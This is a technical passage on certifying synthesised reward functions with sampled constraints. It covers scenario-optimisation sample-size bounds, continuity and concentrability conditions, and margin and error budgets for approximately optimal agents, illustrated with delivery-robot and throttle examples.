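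Generating a pair of trajectories takes little computation. She runs the simulator twice and adds up the discounted features of each run, so she doesn't have to estimate an expectation. Judging which run is better takes longer. At a minute per pair, the 3,260 pairs discussed below would take her 54 hours. For a rule like the grid's, a short monitoring program can label the pairs almost instantly by checking whether the robot entered a hazard and whether it arrived in each run. If she has no opinion about a pair, she can keep it in the sample without imposing a constraint. She can also replace it with another pair, but then the guarantee covers only pairs on which she has an opinion. In either case, the guarantee is about single runs. If moves are random, an acceptable policy can have an unlucky run, and ranking runs correctly doesn't ensure that the policies behind them have the right expected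 values.

### A bound for every reward that fits the sample

Let n be the number of variables in the program, q the violation probability that the designer will tolerate, and b the probability that her sample misleads her. (Papers on sampling usually write ε and δ for q and b, but here those letters already stand for the margin and the difference vectors.) De Farias and Van Roy (2004), in *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, show that if some point satisfies all the constraints and she draws at least

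(4/q) [n ln(12/q) + ln(2/b)]

of them independently, then with probability at least 1 − b, every point that satisfies the whole sample has a violation probability of at most q.

The theorem covers infinitely many points, so one can't prove it by adding up a chance of error for each. But on a list of L constraints, all that matters about a point is which constraints it satisfies. With n variables, the points can produce at most about (eL/n)ⁿ different patterns on the list, far fewer than the 2ᴸ that are conceivable. (In the language of learning theory, the constraints have VC dimension n.)

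The argument uses a hypothetical second sample of the same size m. If a point satisfies the first sample but breaks more than a share q of the population, it will probably break at least qm/2 constraints in the second. The two samples are interchangeable, so the chance that all the broken constraints fall in the second is at most about 2 to the power −qm/2. This chance shrinks exponentially as m grows, while the number of patterns on the combined list grows only as a power of m. When m is large enough, this is therefore unlikely to happen for any pattern.

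De Farias and Van Roy also give a geometric reason for the result. After rescaling, each constraint is a point on a sphere whose dimension depends only on n. A large sample covers the sphere well, so most other constraints lie close to one that the program already imposes.

### A bound for the optimum alone

A designer who uses the solver's optimum needs a guarantee only for that point, not for every point that fits the sample. The optimum depends on only a few of the sampled constraints. These are its *support constraints*, and removing any one of them would change the optimum. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) explains that a support constraint always holds with equality at the optimum, but a constraint that holds with equality need not be a support constraint. A convex program with n variables has at most n support constraints.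 For the delivery robot's two penalties, both constraints that the planner found were support constraints.

Suppose the designer draws N + 1 constraints and sets one aside at random. The optimum for the other N violates that constraint only if adding it would change the optimum, which makes it a support constraint of the full program. A program with n variables has at most n support constraints, so the violation probability is at most n/(N + 1) on average. For n = 10 and N = 3,260, this bound is 0.31 per cent.

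An average leaves room for an occasional bad sample. Markov's inequality turns it into a confidence statement, but with q = 0.01 and b = 10⁻⁶ that takes about n/(qb) = 10⁹ draws. (De Farias and Van Roy note that a bound which Calafiore and Campi developed independently has this order.) Counting does far better. Any n of the N draws determine a candidate optimum without reference to the rest. If the candidate's violation probability is above q, it satisfies the remaining N − n draws with probability at most (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁿ. There are C(N, n) ways to choose the n draws, so

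Pr(violation probability > q) ≤ C(N, n) (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁿ.

About 8,900 draws are now enough.

Campi and Garatti (2007), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Robust Convex Programs*, found the exact answer for fully supported programs, which always have exactly n support constraints. Let F be the distribution of the violation probability v when the program has only n draws. With N draws, exactly one group of n is the support set, so the chances of all the groups add up to one:

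C(N, n) ∫ (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ⁿ dF(v) = 1 for every N ≥ n.

Only F(v) = vⁿ satisfies all these equations. Integrating from q to 1 instead of from 0 to 1 gives the chance that the violation probability exceeds q:

Σᵢ C(N, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, where i runs from 0 to n − 1.

This is the probability of getting fewer than n successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability q. It does not depend on what the constraints are or which distribution they come from. The same sum is an upper bound for every other convex program, so no general bound in terms of n, N and q can be tighter.

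### Ten variables and one per cent

To find the sample size, the designer looks for the smallest N that brings the sum down to b. A computer does this at once, but Chernoff's bound on the tail of a binomial distribution also gives a simple formula that is always sufficient:

N ≥ (2/q) [ln(1/b) + n].

Some papers use a looser formula. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, for example, plots its theoretical sample sizes with (2/q) ln(1/b) + 2n + (2n/q) ln(2/q). These are the sizes for q = 0.01 and b = 10⁻⁶:

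| Bound | 10 variables | 11 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Every point that fits the sample | 34,164 | 37,000 |
| Optimum only, looser formula | 13,380 | 14,442 |
| Optimum only, simple formula | 4,764 | 4,964 |
| Optimum only, exact binomial sum | 3,260 | 3,431 |

The second column of figures is included because the margin counts as a variable. A program that chooses ten weights and maximises the margin has eleven unknowns, since the solver fits both the weights and the margin to the sample. If the designer fixes the margin in advance, or normalises the weights with an equation, the count falls by one. When the margin is a variable, a new comparison also counts as a violation if its preference is in the right direction but smaller than the computed margin. The chance of a reversed preference may therefore be well below q.

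None of these sample sizes depends on the total number of constraints. The robot with ten sensors has 4 × 10¹⁰ Bellman inequalities and 51 unknowns, and the exact sum requires about 9,200 draws. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra draws. Lowering b from one in a million to one in a million million adds 2,763 under the simple formula. Lowering q requires many more, because the sample size grows in proportion to 1/q. If the designer draws the robot's inequalities uniformly, a violation probability of one per cent still allows 400 million of them to fail, and the effect on the agent depends on where they are and how badly they fail. Ruling out even one failure would require a q below 1/(4 × 10¹⁰) and about 5 × 10¹² draws, over a hundred times the number of inequalities.

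The program's structure can reduce the number of draws needed. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) improves the bound for constraints that leave some directions free, and allows several families of constraints, each with its own violation level. The certificates for the grid's two-part rule have this form. With 20 reward features and 30 basis functions for each certificate, the program has 84 unknowns: the 20 feature weights, the threshold t, the margin, and 30 basis weights and a multiplier for each of the two certificates. Each certificate's inequalities involve only 51 of these unknowns, so the simple formula gives 12,964 draws for each family instead of the 19,564 needed for 84 variables.

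### Judging the sample after solving

The number of variables is only an upper limit on the number of support constraints. In *Wait and judge*, Campi and Garatti let the designer solve the program first, count its k support constraints, and then read off a violation bound that depends on k. The counting argument gives a rough version of this. The designer splits b equally over the n + 1 possible values of k and, for each, finds the q at which C(N, k)(1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ equals b/(n + 1). If the robot's program has five support constraints among its 9,200 draws, the bound improves from 1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Campi and Garatti's theorem gives a tighter bound, close to the one for a program with only k variables, which is about 0.25 per cent for k = 5.

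If the sample contains the same inequality twice, removing one copy does not change the solution, so neither copy is a support constraint, even though the solution may depend on that inequality. The designer should therefore count the distinct constraints needed to rebuild the solution, rather than the support constraints.

The confidence level applies to the whole procedure. Before any constraints are drawn, the chance is at most b that the solution's violation probability will exceed the bound for its number of support constraints, k. The chance may be higher than b once we know that k is, say, five. If that count is very rare, the misleading samples might be concentrated among those that produce it. *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) proves that the data alone can't support a guarantee conditional on the observed count, but that a mild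 prior assumption about the distribution of the count is enough to allow one.

A designer may also want to drop some of the constraints she drew, perhaps because a few odd comparisons force the margin close to zero. If she chooses which to drop after seeing the sample, she needs a larger sample. When she discards r draws, the standard guarantee extends the binomial sum to i = r + n − 1 and multiplies it by C(r + n − 1, r). For ten variables and ten discards, the sample must grow from 3,260 to about 6,560. Without the multiplier, about 4,870 would be enough. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2023), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, point out that the existing bound is not tight. They analyse a scheme that solves a cascade of programs and, at each step, removes a set that includes all the constraints holding with equality. Under any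 scheme, the final reward may fail the discarded comparisons, so she shouldn't discard any that concern safety.

If each reward must be 0 or 1, or if a neural network computes the reward, the program is no longer convex, and the number of variables no longer limits the number of support constraints. The counting argument uses convexity only for that limit, so it still works for any method whose solution can be reconstructed from k of the draws (learning theorists call this sample compression), provided that the designer bases the bound on the k she observes. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) develops a full scheme, similar to wait and judge, for non-convex programs with slack. The bound is too weak to be useful if the solution depends on most of the sample.

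The same draws can also support claims about requirements that the program never imposed. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) gives upper bounds on the probability that a fresh case fails such a requirement. The bounds hold for any sampling distribution and need no separate test set. A designer who required only the right order could afterwards bound the probability that a fresh comparison falls short of some larger margin.

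### Samples that prove less than they seem to

The theorems assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. Suppose that the designer evaluates 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable policies and forms all 10,000 pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because they share policies. If she uses each policy in only one pair, she has 100 independent draws. She can get more from the same evaluations by adding the unknown threshold c from the exact method as a variable, which makes each policy a constraint by itself. She can then draw policies one at a time from a single distribution, and 200 evaluations count as 200 draws.

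Successive states of one simulated run aren't independent either. To draw a state-action pair according to a policy's discounted visits, she can start a new run each time, stop it with probability 1 − γ at every step, and keep only the pair where it stops. For γ = 0.99 a run lasts 100 steps on average, so 9,200 draws take about 920,000 steps.

Constraint generation violates the assumption of independent sampling, because the planner picks each new constraint in response to the current reward. The designer can still use it to solve a scenario program quickly if it searches only among constraints she drew beforehand. It then stops at the optimum for the whole sample, so the bound still applies.

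The bound for the optimum also needs a single, well-defined optimum. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) states the usual assumptions that the program is convex and has a unique solution for every possible sample. Linear programs often have many optimal solutions, and if the designer picks the weights she likes best, the theorem doesn't cover her choice. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* recommends a tie-break rule, such as taking the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Alternatively, the designer can use the uniform bound, which needs more samples but covers all weights that satisfy the sampled constraints, including rounded weights that still satisfy them.

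A sampled program may have no optimum, even when the full one does. In the joint program, the Bellman inequalities stop the solver from lowering the values indefinitely, but a small sample may leave some direction in which it can do so. De Farias and Van Roy therefore restrict the weights on the basis functions to a bounded set, which must contain the full program's solution. The designer has to choose such bounds, and any normalisation, before she samples the constraints. Setting w · δ̄ = 1, where δ̄ is the average of the sampled difference vectors, makes every constraint depend on all the draws and invalidates the proof. She can compute δ̄ from a separate preliminary sample instead.

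The coefficients must be exact too. If she estimates feature expectations by simulation, the theorem applies to the noisy constraints she imposed, not the true ones. With ten features between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, each discounted total is at most 20. By Hoeffding's inequality, about two million runs per policy are then enough to estimate all 65,200 feature expectations in 3,260 pairs of policies to within 0.05, with a total failure probability of one in a million. Under an L1 bound on the weights, each comparison is accurate to within 0.1, and she has to add that amount to the required margin. Trajectory pairs don't need these runs because their feature totals are exact.

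For Bellman inequalities, *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* replaces the expected value at the next state with an average over simulated next states. The number of simulations per inequality grows as the inverse square of the permitted error. In 1,000 repetitions on a one-dimensional control problem, the version with estimated transitions needed many more sampled inequalities than the exact version to succeed equally often.

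When one of the conditions on the program or on the choice of constraints fails, the designer can still test the finished reward on fresh, independent draws of constraints. If it satisfies all 1,375, its violation probability is at most one per cent with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, because 0.99 to the power 1,375 is below one in a million. This holds for any number of variables and any method of finding the reward, as long as she can check each constraint exactly. The test needs fewer draws than the 3,260 for synthesis, but the reward is not guaranteed to pass. If it fails and she repairs it, she needs a new test sample. To allow for ten attempts at the same overall confidence, she needs 1,604 draws in each.

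## When does a small violation probability make an optimising agent behave acceptably?

A violation probability is an average over the designer's sampling distribution, but an agent searches for the behaviour with the highest reward rather than sampling from that distribution. If the reward wrongly ranks a few bad behaviours above the good ones, a thorough search will find them, however rare they are in the sample.

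### Rare mistakes that the agent always finds

Suppose a single state has 10,000 actions, only one of which is acceptable. A synthesised reward ranks the acceptable action above 9,989 of the others and below the remaining ten. If the designer samples uniformly from the comparisons between the acceptable action and each of the others, the violation probability is 10/9,999, or about 0.1 per cent, but an optimal agent will always take one of the ten actions ranked above the acceptable one.

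A test on fresh draws doesn't help much. This reward satisfies all 1,375 comparisons with probability 0.999 to the power 1,375, so it has a one in four chance of passing. If it passes, the test's conclusion that the violation probability is at most one per cent is true. How often the agent misbehaves depends on how many actions it compares. An agent that compares the acceptable action with one other, chosen at random, misbehaves 0.1 per cent of the time. With 100 others the figure is about 10 per cent, and with 1,000 it is 65 per cent.

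Sequences of decisions can make the mismatch worse. Suppose the penalties for the delivery robot are 3.9 per lawn and 4.5 per flight of stairs. Crossing the lawn saves four minutes at ten of the fifteen junctions and two at the other five, so it gains 0.1 at each of the ten and loses 1.9 at each of the five. Every flight of stairs saves three minutes and so loses 1.5. Ten gains of 0.1 can't make up for one loss, so a policy outscores staying on the path only if it makes no losing choice. That leaves 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 policies out of 14,348,907, or 0.007 per cent. A random policy almost always makes some losing choice, which hides the error in the lawn penalty, but the optimal policy crosses all ten lawns where there is a gain.

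Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove a corresponding result for rewards learned from data. They measure a learned reward by its average error on the data distribution, and the resulting policy by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy. A sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error, there are realistic data distributions under which a policy optimal for the learned reward has high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises the agent for straying from a reference policy.

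The two halves of this result are compatible because what counts as "sufficiently low" depends on the data distribution. If a state-action pair has probability D in the data and the average error is e, the error at that pair can be as large as e/D. With 10,000 equally likely actions, the average error must be below 0.00001 to guarantee that every error is below 0.1.

### How badly and how often

For Bellman inequalities, one formula shows what a small violation probability leaves open. Let ζ(s, a) be the amount by which the inequality for s and a fails, or 0 if it holds. Lowering the reward by ζ(s, a), as in the earlier correction for approximate inequalities, gives for every policy π

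R · ρ(π) ≤ ν · V + Σ₍s,a₎ ρ(π)(s, a) ζ(s, a).

The sum is the error in the ceiling. It is at most the largest violation, ζₘₐₓ, times the discounted number of visits π makes to the set of broken pairs, B. The scenario theorem bounds ψ(B), the probability of B under the sampling distribution ψ, but neither of these two factors. A single broken pair can be a negligible fraction of the 4 × 10¹⁰ pairs, but if the agent can stay there, the discounted error adds up to 100 times the violation at that pair when γ = 0.99.

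To make the certificate valid, the designer can show that no inequality fails by much, or that no policy that matters visits B often.

### When few violations must also be small

Suppose the 10,000 actions are evenly spaced throttle settings between 0 and 1, and the reward changes by at most 2 per unit of throttle. If a bad setting outscores the acceptable one by h, every setting within h/2 of the bad one also outscores the acceptable one. These settings make up at least a share h/2 of the range, even if the bad setting is at one end. So if the violation probability is 0.001, h can be at most 0.002.

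The bad settings could still win by up to 0.002. But if the designer had required a margin of 0.01, each broken comparison would fall short of that margin by at most 0.002, and the acceptable setting would still win by at least 0.008. Continuity and a margin together thus extend a guarantee about most comparisons to all of them. The designer must also leave a buffer around the acceptable setting where the margin isn't required, because a reward that changes by at most 2 per unit can't create a margin of 0.01 between settings less than 0.005 apart.

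Suppose the shortfall in an inequality changes by at most L per unit of distance between state-action pairs (it is Lipschitz with constant L), and let g(r) be a lower bound on the probability that ψ gives to any ball of radius r. If the inequality at one pair fails by h, the inequalities at all pairs within distance h/L also fail, and these pairs have probability at least g(h/L). So if ψ(B) is below g(h/L), no inequality fails by h or more.

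The weakness of this argument is that small balls have very low probability in high dimensions. If states and actions together fill a cube of side 1 in D dimensions, and distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, a ball of radius r around a corner has probability rᴰ under uniform sampling. The table shows what is needed to keep every violation below L/100 in a program with 51 unknowns, for b = 10⁻⁶. The last column gives the number of points in a regular grid where every state-action pair is within 0.01 of a grid point.

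| Dimensions D | Violation probability needed | Random draws (simple formula) | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 12,964 | 50 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 million | 2,500 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 130 million | 125,000 |
| 11 | 10⁻²² | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ |

Imposing the inequalities at the grid points gives the same limit on violations with certainty, so a designer who relies on continuity alone is better off with a grid if she can build one. Neither method is feasible for ten continuous sensors and a continuous action.

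### The full argument for one expert policy

*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* develops the continuity argument into a complete method. Its task is to find a cost function under which an expert's policy π₀ is close to optimal, when states and actions are continuous and the transitions, costs and basis functions are all Lipschitz. The cost is w · φ(s, a), a weighted sum of features, and the value function is Φβ. Because the agent minimises cost, the Bellman inequalities point the other way. Define the surplus of a pair as

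z(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) − (Φβ)(s) + γ E[(Φβ)(s′)].

The program minimises ζ over w, β and ζ ≥ 0, subject to

w · μ(π₀) − ν · Φβ ≤ ζ,

z(s, a) ≥ −ζ for every s and a,

∫ z(s, a) d(s, a) = 1,

and an L1 bound of θ on each of w and β.

The normalisation requires the integral to equal 1. Without it, a constant cost would be a perfect solution, since it makes every policy optimal. When ζ = 0 and the starting distribution covers the whole state space, a constant cost makes the surplus zero everywhere, so the integral can't be 1.

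When ζ is positive, the normalisation can allow a cost function that is zero everywhere. Let U be the volume of the state-action space, and set the cost to zero and the value function to the constant −1/[(1 − γ)U]. The surplus is then 1/U everywhere, so it integrates to 1, and all the constraints hold with ζ = 1/[(1 − γ)U]. If the program returns a ζ that large, the designer therefore has no evidence that the cost explains the expert's behaviour.

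If ζ is small, the expert is nearly optimal. By the first constraint, the expert's expected cost is at most ν · Φβ + ζ. By the second, every policy's cost is at least ν · Φβ − ζ/(1 − γ), because a shortfall of ζ can recur at each step. The expert's cost therefore exceeds the lowest possible by at most

ζ + ζ/(1 − γ) = [(2 − γ)/(1 − γ)] ζ.

The converse also holds if the value function can be any Lipschitz function. If the expert is within this amount of optimal under some cost, adding ζ/(1 − γ) to each optimal value lowers every surplus by ζ, and the result satisfies both constraints. The factor is 21 for γ = 0.95 and 101 for γ = 0.99.

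The surplus condition can't be imposed at every point of a continuous space, so the method draws N state-action pairs and imposes it only at those. Let ζ_N be the optimum of this sampled program. By Theorem 4.1, if N is the scenario theorem's sample size for a violation probability of g(h/L), the returned cost satisfies the full program with ζ_N + h in place of ζ, with probability at least 1 − b. Here L is the product of θ and a sum of terms for the steepness of the cost features, the basis functions and the transitions. Since the sampled program has fewer constraints, ζ_N can't exceed the full program's optimum. If the features and basis can express the true cost and its value function, ζ_N is zero and ζ_N + h reduces to h. A large ζ_N is a sign that the basis is too small. N grows exponentially with the dimension of the state-action space.

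The experiment uses a system with one state variable x and one action a, both between −10 and 10. The next state is −1.5x + a plus noise, the true cost is x² + a², and γ is 0.99. The nine cost features are the products of 1, x or x² with 1, a or a², and the three value features are 1, x and x². Over 1,000 independent runs for each setting, the proportion of runs in which the returned cost met the theorem's criterion rose with the sample size. The average ζ_N also rose, as expected when a program has more constraints.

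These results needed far fewer samples than the theory requires. The volume here is 400, so the zero cost already achieves ζ = 0.25, and a useful h has to be much smaller than that. For h = 0.025, θ = 1 and b = 10⁻⁶, the theorem requires roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ draws, mostly because the feature x²a² can change by 2,000 per unit of x. The gap is encouraging but says little about harder problems, since the true cost was within the span of the features and there were only two dimensions. The paper also compares the expert's cost with the best achievable under the average of the 1,000 learned costs. Averaging can cancel the errors of single runs, so this comparison makes the method look better than a designer's single run would.

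For reward synthesis, the theorem has a more basic limit. It concerns one expert policy and shows that this policy is nearly optimal, without separating it from any unacceptable policy. A constant cost is only the extreme case; a cost can also satisfy the normalisation and still tie the expert with a policy that the designer would reject. To separate them, she can add a term ε l(s, a) for departures from π₀ to the inequalities, as in the joint program. However, the usual l jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the action differs from the expert's, which breaks the continuity that the proof needs. If π₀ changes smoothly with the state, the distance between a and π₀(s) is a suitable replacement. In terms of rewards, if π₀ is within η of the ceiling and no inequality fails by more than ζ, an optimal agent's total discounted distance from the expert's actions is at most

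[η + ζ/(1 − γ)]/ε.

If a feature jumps at the edge of a hazard, an inequality can fail just inside the hazard even though all the neighbouring inequalities outside it hold. To address this, the designer can make the feature rise gradually over a strip outside the edge, or sample each hazard separately.

### Sampling where the agent will go

Small violations are unnecessary if the agent seldom meets the broken pairs. Suppose that for some constant K a policy π satisfies

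(1 − γ) ρ(π)(B) ≤ K ψ(B).

The left side is the share of π's discounted visits that fall in B. If ψ(B) ≤ q, then the error in the ceiling for π is at most K q ζₘₐₓ/(1 − γ). If the designer samples pairs exactly as π visits them, K is 1. In that case, with q = 0.001, ζₘₐₓ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the error is at most 0.1, regardless of the number of states.

De Farias and Van Roy proved their result for planning using an idealised distribution, which draws states according to how often an optimal policy visits them, weighted by a function like the v in their earlier error bound. If the feature weights are suitably bounded and enough constraints are sampled from this distribution, the sampled program's average error very probably exceeds the full program's by at most a chosen fraction of the average optimal value.

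Drawing the sample requires knowing an optimal policy. Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar point out that this in turn requires the optimal values, which the program is supposed to approximate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call the scenario unrealistic. They add that the result extends to any sampling distribution, but the error grows with the mismatch between that distribution and the one based on an optimal policy, and nothing controls this mismatch in general.

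Synthesis adds to the circularity, because the optimal policy depends on a reward that the designer finds only after drawing the sample. Sampling from the visits of her acceptable policy π₀ does not solve this, because π₀ is optimal only if the synthesis has succeeded, which the sample was meant to establish. In the example with 10,000 actions, every draw from π₀'s behaviour is the acceptable action, so the violation probability under this distribution is zero and the other 9,999 actions remain untested. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds* suggests using the expert's visits as a topic for future research, in the hope of a bound that scales better.

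Trying every action in the states that π₀ visits is better but still not enough. If V is far too low in a state just off π₀'s route, the inequality for the move into that state can hold even though the move leads to high reward. The violated inequalities are then in states further on, which π₀ never visits.

### A condition on the broken pairs only

Fathi and Lee (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, relax the requirement on the sampling distribution. They study planning with a known cost, and they build new basis functions by applying the Bellman operator, which computes the best immediate cost plus discounted future value, to the current approximation. Their condition, called localised concentrability, needs a constant K for which

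K ψ(B) ≥ the optimal policy's share of visits to states where its own action's inequality fails.

If this condition holds for every solution that the random sample could produce, then with probability at least 1 − b, the sampled program's average error exceeds the full program's by at most 2Kqζ*/(1 − γ), where ζ* is the largest violation along the optimal policy's actions. The factor of 2 arises because the bound covers error in both directions. A ceiling can be violated only from above, so a designer who sets one needs only half the bound, Kqζ*/(1 − γ).

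"Localised" means that the two distributions need to be comparable only on sets of inequalities that can fail. A stronger condition, but one that is easier to state, is that ψ gives positive probability to the optimal action in every state. K can then be the largest value, over all states, of the optimal policy's share of visits to the state divided by that probability. This ratio may be very large. For the robot with 4 × 10¹⁰ pairs, a fixed start state receives at least 1% of the visits when γ = 0.99, so the ratio is at least 4 × 10⁸ under uniform sampling.

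Fathi and Lee's second sample can reduce K. It is a curated set of inequalities that they impose alongside the random draws, and they can choose it by any method as long as they do so before drawing the random ones. The scenario bound still applies with the same number of draws, because a fixed set of extra constraints only narrows the choice of weights. A designer can therefore impose the inequalities at the start, along known routes and around every hazard without weakening the guarantee. These inequalities always hold, so they are never in B and don't count in the localised condition.

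Fathi and Lee draw a new random sample after adding each basis function, because they computed that function from the old sample. A designer who sees a sampled program fail and adds a reward feature to repair it also needs a new sample. If she reuses the old one, the scenario bound no longer covers the result.

They tested the method on inventory problems with perishable stock, with up to sixteen numbers in the state, and used 50,000 random draws per round. On the largest problems, their relative error measure averaged 0.00002, against 19 for basis functions chosen by experts. But they computed this measure only at the curated states. Their bound on the error elsewhere includes a term for states outside the curated set. They describe this term as generally the largest, and further rounds don't reduce it. The experiment is good evidence for the learned basis functions, but it doesn't show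 that the unsampled inequalities hold.

### Which assumptions can a designer check?

She can check what she chose herself, because she knows the sampling distribution, and therefore g, and can calculate the steepness of the features and basis functions from their formulas. The transitions are harder to check. If she has equations for them, she can calculate a Lipschitz constant, but simulator runs give only a lower estimate because they may miss the steepest place. If a difference of a millimetre determines whether a robot passes a doorpost or hits it, the transitions have no useful constant unless noise smooths the outcome. In the one-dimensional experiment, the constant for the transitions is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise, so halving the noise's standard deviation quadruples the constant.

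If rewards are at most 1 and the approximate values lie between 0 and 100, no inequality can fail by more than 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. This bound on the largest violation is crude, but it may be hard to improve without continuity.

The designer cannot check the optimal policy's concentrability constant in advance, because both the policy and the states it visits depend on the reward. Lakshminarayanan and Bhatnagar's error bound avoids the constant but depends on the unknown optimal values instead.

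For a list of m policies, K is known if ψ is chosen to be the average of their visit distributions. No policy on the list then visits B more than m times as often as ψ does, so K = m. With 50 policies, a largest violation of 1 and γ = 0.99, keeping the error to 0.1 requires q = 0.00002, or about 6.5 million draws with 51 unknowns. The bound covers only policies on the list, which may not include the agent's eventual policy.

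A condition on the environment can bound K for every policy. Suppose no action leads to any state s′ with probability above Cψ(s′). Then, after the start, the agent's share of visits to s′ is also at most Cψ(s′) under any policy. If the designer samples actions uniformly and puts the start state's inequalities in the curated set, K is at most C|A| for all policies, including the one optimal under the unknown reward. For instance, if every move scatters the robot evenly over at least one per cent of its states and ψ is uniform, C is 100 and four actions give K = 400. Keeping the error to 0.1 then requires about 52 million draws if the largest violation is 1, and about 5.2 × 10⁹ with the crude bound of 100. Both are below the 4 × 10¹⁰ inequalities of the full program. But few robots move so randomly. If moves are deterministic, C is at least the number of states, and the condition gives no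 saving.

The circularity is easier to break once the program has returned a reward, because the designer can run a planner on that reward and see which policy it finds. If that policy is unacceptable and outscores π₀, she can add it as a constraint and solve again, as in constraint generation. This check searches directly for the highest-scoring policy, so its reliability depends on the planner rather than the sampling distribution.

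## How large must the margin be if the agent is only approximately optimal?

Planners stop early and learning agents get stuck, so the policy that controls the robot usually has a slightly lower value than the best one. Let V_max be the highest value that any policy achieves from the start, and let the margin m be the amount by which the best unacceptable deterministic policy falls short of V_max. The larger m is, the further the agent can fall short of V_max and still behave acceptably.

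### What a margin guarantees

Any deterministic policy whose value is less than m below the optimum, V_max, is acceptable, because an unacceptable one has a value of at most V_max − m. The inequality has to be strict, since an unacceptable policy may lie exactly m below the optimum.

The margin ε that the exact method computes is a safe value for m because every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one by at least ε, even though the program compares only neighbouring policies.

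Many learned policies choose actions at random, often because the agent is still exploring. The occupancy measure of such a policy π is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies πᵢ, with weights λᵢ that add up to 1. Value is linear in the occupancy measure, so the loss is a weighted average too:

V_max − V(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ [V_max − V(πᵢ)].

No bracket is negative, and the bracket of every unacceptable policy is at least m. If the unacceptable policies have a total weight of u, the loss is at least u · m. A policy with a loss of α therefore satisfies

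u ≤ α/m.

This bound can't be improved. An agent that plays an optimal policy with probability 1 − α/m, and otherwise an unacceptable policy worth V_max − m, loses exactly α. A margin can therefore limit how often a randomising agent plays an unacceptable policy, but it can rule this out only if the agent is exactly optimal.

The weight u also differs from the share of runs in which something goes wrong. Suppose that a robot in a single-state problem chooses at every step between a path with reward 1 and a lawn with reward 0, with γ = 0.99. The two deterministic policies are worth 100 and 0, so m is 100. A robot that takes the lawn with probability 0.01 at each step loses 1 in expectation, which gives u = 0.01. A second robot chooses once, at the start, staying on the lawn forever with probability 0.01 and on the path otherwise. Both robots have the same expected discounted visits, but the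 first crosses the lawn at least once in 63 per cent of runs of 100 steps, and the second in 1 per cent. A designer who objects to even one crossing should make the agent deterministic, for example by having it always take its most likely action. She then has to evaluate the new policy, because it may be worth less than the random one.

### Which errors grow with the reward

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the margin m by ten without changing any preference. This helps if the planner stops at a fixed absolute tolerance, though it will need more iterations to get there. If the planner instead comes within one per cent of the range of possible values, its error also grows tenfold and α/m stays the same.

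A margin of 0.7 is meaningful only if the designer states the reward scale and the agent's error on the same scale. With rewards between −1 and 1, values span a range of 2/(1 − γ), which is 40 for γ = 0.95. A margin of 0.7 then requires the agent's error to be within 1.75 per cent of that range.

### An error budget

The margin a synthesis program computes is usually larger than the m the designer can rely on, because the program may have used estimated feature expectations and some constraints may not meet the computed margin.

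To estimate a policy's feature expectations, she runs it n times in a simulator and averages the discounted total of each feature. Such runs are called rollouts. If a feature lies between 0 and 1, its total in one run lies between 0 and G = 1/(1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities, the average misses the true expectation by more than κ with probability at most 2 exp(−2nκ²/G²). With d features and M policies there are dM averages, and the chance that any of them misses is at most dM times as large. Setting that chance equal to b gives

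n = [G²/(2κ²)] ln(2dM/b).

There is a catch in using these estimates. The program picks the weights after seeing the averages, so she can't treat w as fixed and apply Hoeffding's inequality to w · μ directly. She needs a bound that holds for all weights at once, and an L1 bound on w supplies it. If μ̂ is the vector of averages, then

|w · (μ̂ − μ)| ≤ Σᵢ |wᵢ| |μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ κ,

because the absolute weights add up to at most 1. One accurate estimate per feature therefore serves every reward the program might return. If each weight may instead lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the error can be as large as dκ. She can recover the smaller bound by dividing the returned weights by the sum of their absolute values, as long as she divides the margin by the same number.

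Each comparison involves two policies, so estimation can distort it by 2κ. Let ξ be the largest amount by which any constraint falls short of the required margin ε. Then m is at least ε − 2κ − ξ, and a deterministic policy with a loss of α is acceptable if

α + 2κ + ξ < ε.

Suppose that a designer has 20 features, γ = 0.95, and one acceptable policy with 300 neighbours. For κ = 0.1 and b = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives about 464,000 runs for each of the 301 policies, or 140 million in all. Cutting every run off after 200 steps adds at most 0.0007 to the error of a comparison, which we can ignore. If the program reports a margin of 1, the budget looks like this:

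| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Margin computed by the program, ε | 1.00 |
| Rollout error, 2κ | 0.20 |
| Largest remaining shortfall, ξ | 0.10 |
| Left for the agent's own error, m | 0.70 |

Value iteration, a planning method that updates every state's value until the values settle, gives a suitable bound on α. If the last update changed no value by more than h, the greedy policy for those values is within 2γh/(1 − γ) of optimal. For h = 0.01 this is 0.38, so the planner's policy is acceptable. A randomised policy with the same loss could still put 54 per cent of its weight on unacceptable policies. Keeping that weight to one per cent would require a loss of at most 0.007.

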